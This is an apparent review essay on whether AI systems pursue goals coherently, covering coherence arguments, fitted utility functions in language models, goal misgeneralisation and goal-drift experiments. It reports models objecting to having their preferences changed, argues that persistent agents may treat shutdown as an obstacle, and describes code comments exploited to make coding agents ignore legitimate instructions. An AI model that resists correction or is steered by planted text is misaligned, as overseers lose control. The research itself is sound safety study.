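$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

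A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards twitching, since it earns 1 at every step and every other policy earns less. Nobody can exploit the robot, because it would never pay to swap one thing for another. The utility theorem constrains behaviour more when its outcomes are states of the world, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences concern only states. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness has a similar loophole.

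Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it could contain a superb model of the world that has no effect on its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but the coherence arguments were supposed to work without relying on facts about what engineers would build.

Katja Grace replied in 2021 that coherence still pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour. Many systems already care about some outcomes, though not consistently. When their choices conflict, they do worse by their own standards, which gives the system itself, its designers or its competitors a reason to remove the conflict. Each repair makes the system more like an agent that consistently promotes certain outcomes. This seems right, but only for systems that already have some preferences about outcomes, so it applies to the mouse with circular preferences and not to the twitching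 robot.

Ngo answered by comparing utilities to the health points of video game characters. A doctor might find such points useful for deciding whom to treat first, but an engineer who tried to maximise an artificial liver's health points would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. He thinks utilities are a similarly poor guide to designing a mind, because they leave out the concepts and instincts that make up goals. Defenders of utility functions can reply that a sound theory of triage would still be a great advance. They can also look for extra conditions that exclude utility functions like the twitching robot's.

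An agent can also avoid exploitation without a complete set of preferences. Suppose a mouse prefers a big cheese to a small one but cannot rank either against water. It might swap the big cheese for water and then the water for the small cheese, and end up worse off. The mouse can prevent this by refusing any swap that would leave it with an item worse than one it had earlier. To do this, it must remember what it has had, but it doesn't need a utility function.

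The utility premise is therefore too strong. But Shah still expects an agent to be goal-directed most of the time if it really does maximise the expectation of an explicitly represented utility function, because anything that someone can write down must be fairly simple, and simple utility functions tend to produce goal-directed behaviour. This supports the wider claim about rationality, which then depends on whether a system given an explicit goal will pursue it.

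### Preferences that nobody wrote down

Large language models provide a test of whether coherent preferences require an explicit utility function, because their developers don't normally supply one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome $x$ a utility with an average $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and fitted these numbers to the choices:

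$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ averages 1, $y$ averages 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with 25% for coin flips. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, including some that nobody intended. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly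 ten American ones.

The results depended heavily on how the questions were worded. When a critic rephrased them, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. One of the paper's co-authors agreed that the models have no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one life for one life.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, objected that fitting utilities to a fixed set of choices is too easy. If a model prefers a drug that eases a disease to a new concert hall, it should also prefer a drug that cures the disease to the concert hall. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Another language model checked the order. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes and counted the cases in which the tested model's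 preference for an outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict enough to count a dip from 50% to 48% as a failure, but a model that always rejects the statement passes. Still, the largest model was less coherent than the middle one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that coherence simply grows with scale. Reasoning improved every model's results, although none of them received a new goal.

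A preference can also be coherent without influencing what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* first confirmed that fitted utilities predicted about 94% of seven models' choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a fictional competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the entry written for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Telling the models how much a good performance mattered produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so they had room to improve.

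Measurements of these preferences also depend on which answers the models are allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that models' stated values correlated better with their forced choices in concrete scenarios when the models could give neutral answers to abstract questions about values. When they could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many kept answering that it depends, and the correlation fell to zero or below. The models' preferences may look complete partly because researchers don't let them decline to choose.

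Giving an agent its user's utility function raises a related difficulty. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate people's preferences in money. If someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a vase, they should pay $10 to swap the vase for the lamp. The models' estimates failed checks like this one, so no single utility function could reproduce them. An agent that maximised a function fitted to such estimates could be coherent and still misrepresent its user's preferences.

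### Persistence without a written goal

Nate Soares argues that a competent agent will pursue a goal effectively whether or not anybody writes the goal down. Long real-world tasks bring unexpected obstacles. An agent building a large program might find that a library is missing, then that a test fails, then that the design can't work. If it changed goals at each obstacle, it would never finish. A system that succeeds at such tasks must keep returning to the same goal, which from the outside looks like wanting something. Soares makes no claim about the system's internal states.

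He considers the point almost tautological, which limits what it can establish. A superhuman chess program keeps pursuing checkmate whatever its opponent plays, but it considers only legal moves, so it never tries to distract the opponent. How far an agent's persistence extends seems to depend on which actions it considers, and success at long tasks doesn't determine this by itself.

If Soares is right, an explicit goal explains less of an agent's persistence than the rationality claim implies. He also warns that the target an agent keeps returning to may not be the one its designers chose. People invented birth control, for example, even though evolution had selected them for leaving descendants.

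### From the stated goal to the pursued one

The uptake premise failed for the mouse that kept walking left after someone moved the cheese to the right. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the specified goal. In the best-known experiment, published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a platform game with a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Putting the coin in random places in even a small share of the training levels made this failure much rarer.

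A DeepMind team led by Shah collected more examples in the same year. One agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed the guide and received penalties. A language model had learned from examples to ask for unknown quantities before doing a sum. It sometimes asked a question even when the sum had no unknowns.

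The coin agent didn't receive its goal as an input. Stating the goal at run time helps, but training still affects how a model responds to the statement, as when the model in the grid world fetched a useless key. More worryingly, *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents based on three models readily broke instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon those values. Comments in the code were enough to exploit this, so someone who can edit the code could invent a security problem to get the agent to ignore a legitimate instruction.

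Replacing the goal directly gives a cleaner test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a fund's shares in a simulation, one quarter at a time. The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation, initially set the goal of maximising profit. After 15 quarters, the researchers changed the goal in the prompt to minimising carbon emissions, without announcing the change, and ran ten more quarters. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to switch, although Sonnet did well when it reasoned first.

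The instructed mouse only needed a new signal, but these two models had both a new prompt and a long record of their own behaviour, and they followed the record. The experiment doesn't show whether they overlooked the prompt or gave it less weight than their past decisions.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

The coin agent's mistake was systematic, because it kept going to the same wrong place. An agent can also fail in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these failures with a standard formula from statistics:

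$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is how far the system's average result is from the target, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. Suppose three mice are trying to stop on the cheese:

| Where the mouse stops | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always two squares too far | 4 | 0 | 0% |
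| Two squares too far or two squares short, equally often | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| On the cheese or two squares too far, equally often | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The first mouse behaves as if it had the wrong goal, and the second as if it had the right one but couldn't aim.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers from each model to most questions and adapted this formula to each task. The tasks included answering science questions, repairing real software and answering questions about a model's attitude to safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025. In every setting, errors became less coherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

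Difficulty could explain this, since hard questions need more thought, so the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer answers were about as accurate but substantially less coherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were, if anything, less coherent, though that trend was noisy.

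In another experiment, networks of different sizes were trained to imitate a simple procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance. The networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably, which weakly supports the uptake premise but counts against persistence.

Random answers needn't indicate a weak goal. A mouse that can't smell the cheese has to guess where it is, however much it wants to eat it. On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers partly allowed for this by asking the frontier models for probabilities, so that an unsure model could report the same uncertainty every time. Error-incoherence can also mislead because it measures variance as a proportion of total error. If a model's squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and its variance from 2 to 1, its error-incoherence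 rises from 20% to 50%, even though the model has become less erratic.

Nearly all these tasks had an exact target, such as a correct answer or a set of tests to pass, and exact targets evidently don't guarantee consistent behaviour. But the experiments didn't compare stated goals with unstated ones, so they can't show whether stating a goal helps. Larger reasoning budgets made most models' errors slightly more coherent. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but averaging is rarely possible for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

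Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Bias, as they define it, includes both the gap between behaviour and the training objective, as with the coin, and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended, as with the cleaning agent that brings in dirt. However, the tasks they studied had almost none of the second gap. When designers specify the objective badly, Hägele and colleagues expect this gap to become the main source of error as models improve, because greater ability removes the other errors but not this one.

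### Goal drift

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its stated goal during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) designed the share-trading simulation in *Technical Report* to measure it. The agent is given a goal, such as minimising emissions, and then receives news about more profitable rivals and emails from unhappy investors. None of these messages contains an instruction to change the goal. The drift score compares the agent's investments with those of an agent that receives no such messages. If the agent without the messages puts 80% of its budget into shares that suit the goal and the agent with them puts in 60%, the score is 0.2.

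The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Adding that this was the agent's only goal, and that it should completely ignore the competing one, significantly reduced drift in every case. The wording of an explicit goal therefore strongly affects drift. The plain prompt may also have been ambiguous, because a sensible fund manager told to pursue profit might still listen to investors who care about emissions.

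Emphasis was less effective in another version, where the agent pursued profit as a temporary means and then had to return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it didn't sell quite all of the old ones.

Arike and colleagues investigated why agents drifted from their original instruction. Filling the temporary phase with a single message of the same length caused much less drift, so the distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. Filling it with meaningless replies attributed to the agent caused more drift. This suggests that the models were continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

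Newer models drift much less. When Menon and colleagues repeated the pressure test, every model except GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps. But when those models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. Some of the others identified the right goal and put new money into the right shares, but didn't sell the wrong ones.

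A more recent study, *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), used far longer tasks and no deliberate pressure. Agents built 3D browser games from written specifications of 2,500 to 5,100 words. The systems included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. A typical game took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the system. According to the development logs, the agents rarely lost track of the goal, but the best system averaged 64.7 out of 100 for meeting the functional requirements. By November 2026, agents seemed to have less trouble keeping to a clearly stated goal for several hours than achieving it.

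### Restating and storing the goal

Repeating a goal should reduce drift if drift comes from the goal getting lost among everything else in a model's context. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three small or older open models that played customers in conversations with a shop or an airline. It measured how far each model's predictions differed from those of GPT-4.1, the reference for behaviour that fits the goal. The difference levelled off over the conversation. Restating the customer's goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the estimated level for the smallest Llama model from 20.4 to 17.6, but in some cases drift resumed after the reminder. The measure partly reflects how much a model resembles GPT-4.1, but a separate judge also rated the conversations with reminders more highly.

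Reminding a model of its original goal doesn't help if the goal has changed. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) represents a task as a set of requirements that the user can add, delete or replace. For instance, a user might ask for a program in one language, then switch to another and withdraw a restriction. On the hardest conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 18.4% of tasks completely, compared with 59.2% when it received the final request in one message. Performance was only slightly lower in conversations of the same length without changes than with a single message, so length was not the main problem.

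The researchers then tried to fix the problem with StateForge, a system in which a second model keeps an up-to-date list of requirements and passes it to the model that does the task.

| What the model receives | Average score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation, with running summaries | 0.354 |
| The conversation, compressed in two stages | 0.392 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
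| The conversation and a perfectly correct list | 0.549 |
| The final request in one message | 0.778 |

This is some of the most direct evidence for the rationality claim. An explicit, separately stored goal improved the results, while summaries of the same conversation barely helped. But even a perfect list recovered less than half of the loss. The old requirements were still in the conversation and apparently still influenced the answer. It may be necessary both to store the right goal and to remove the wrong ones, along with any conclusions the model drew from them.

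Agents also lose track of how much they have done. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (*Push Your Agent*, 2026) asked agents to find between 10 and 100 suitable items in collections of software code. The individual items were fairly easy, but the agents often submitted duplicates or stopped too early. With two standard set-ups, GPT-5.4 completed 30.6% and 16.7% of the tasks. Preventing it from finishing before it reached the target did not make large tasks reliable. When a controller outside the model recorded which items the model had submitted and which pages it had searched, success rose to 69.4% and 77.8%, with no duplicates.

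The goal was equally explicit in all these conditions. The improvement came from tracking progress towards it, which resembles the second half of Colas and colleagues' definition of a goal, the function that measures progress. Besides keeping records, the controller removed duplicates before submission and moved the search on to new pages, so it did some of the work of pursuing the goal. The combined system became more consistent, but the experiment doesn't establish that the language model itself did.

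### Whether success would be welcome

Seth Herd, who writes about aligning language model agents, thinks stated goals could make AI safer. Training rewards behaviour, so people have to guess which goal has formed. A developer could instead wait until a system understands a great deal and then choose its goal from the things it already understands, for example by describing the goal in a prompt. People could inspect that goal and correct it before the system became too capable to control.

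*Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) makes a related case for storing goals and their prerequisites in an explicit graph. When a plan fails, an engineer can trace which prerequisite was missing. This works only if the agent judges correctly whether it has met each prerequisite. So far, the evidence that such graphs improve performance comes from Minecraft. Inspecting a goal also reveals little if the system doesn't pursue it. In the trading simulation, two of the models went on maximising profit after the prompt was rewritten to say "minimise emissions".

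Shah thinks the danger lies in pursuing a goal effectively. Many arguments that advanced AI would seek power or resist correction assume a goal-directed system, and for such a system even a slightly wrong goal could be catastrophic. A utility function that wrongly approves of one history in which somebody stubs a toe does little harm, but an error about a broad concept, such as whether people care that their experiences are real, could do enormous harm. Since coherence doesn't force a system to be goal-directed, he suggests trying to build capable systems that aren't. Soares would doubt that this can work for long tasks, because he thinks the persistence they require would also make a system treat an attempt to shut it down as an obstacle.

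Inconsistency in pursuing goals can be a safeguard. Menon and colleagues point out that current agents have trouble deceiving people over long periods partly because they don't keep to their goals reliably, and that agents that did might also be harder to correct. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models expressed stronger objections to having their preferences changed in future. They add that this doesn't mean current models actively resist such changes. Expressed preferences have also turned out to be a poor guide to how models act.

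Herd's hope depends on agents holding firmly to a goal but giving it up when the right person changes it. GPT-5.1 did both in the trading simulation, though the stakes were low.
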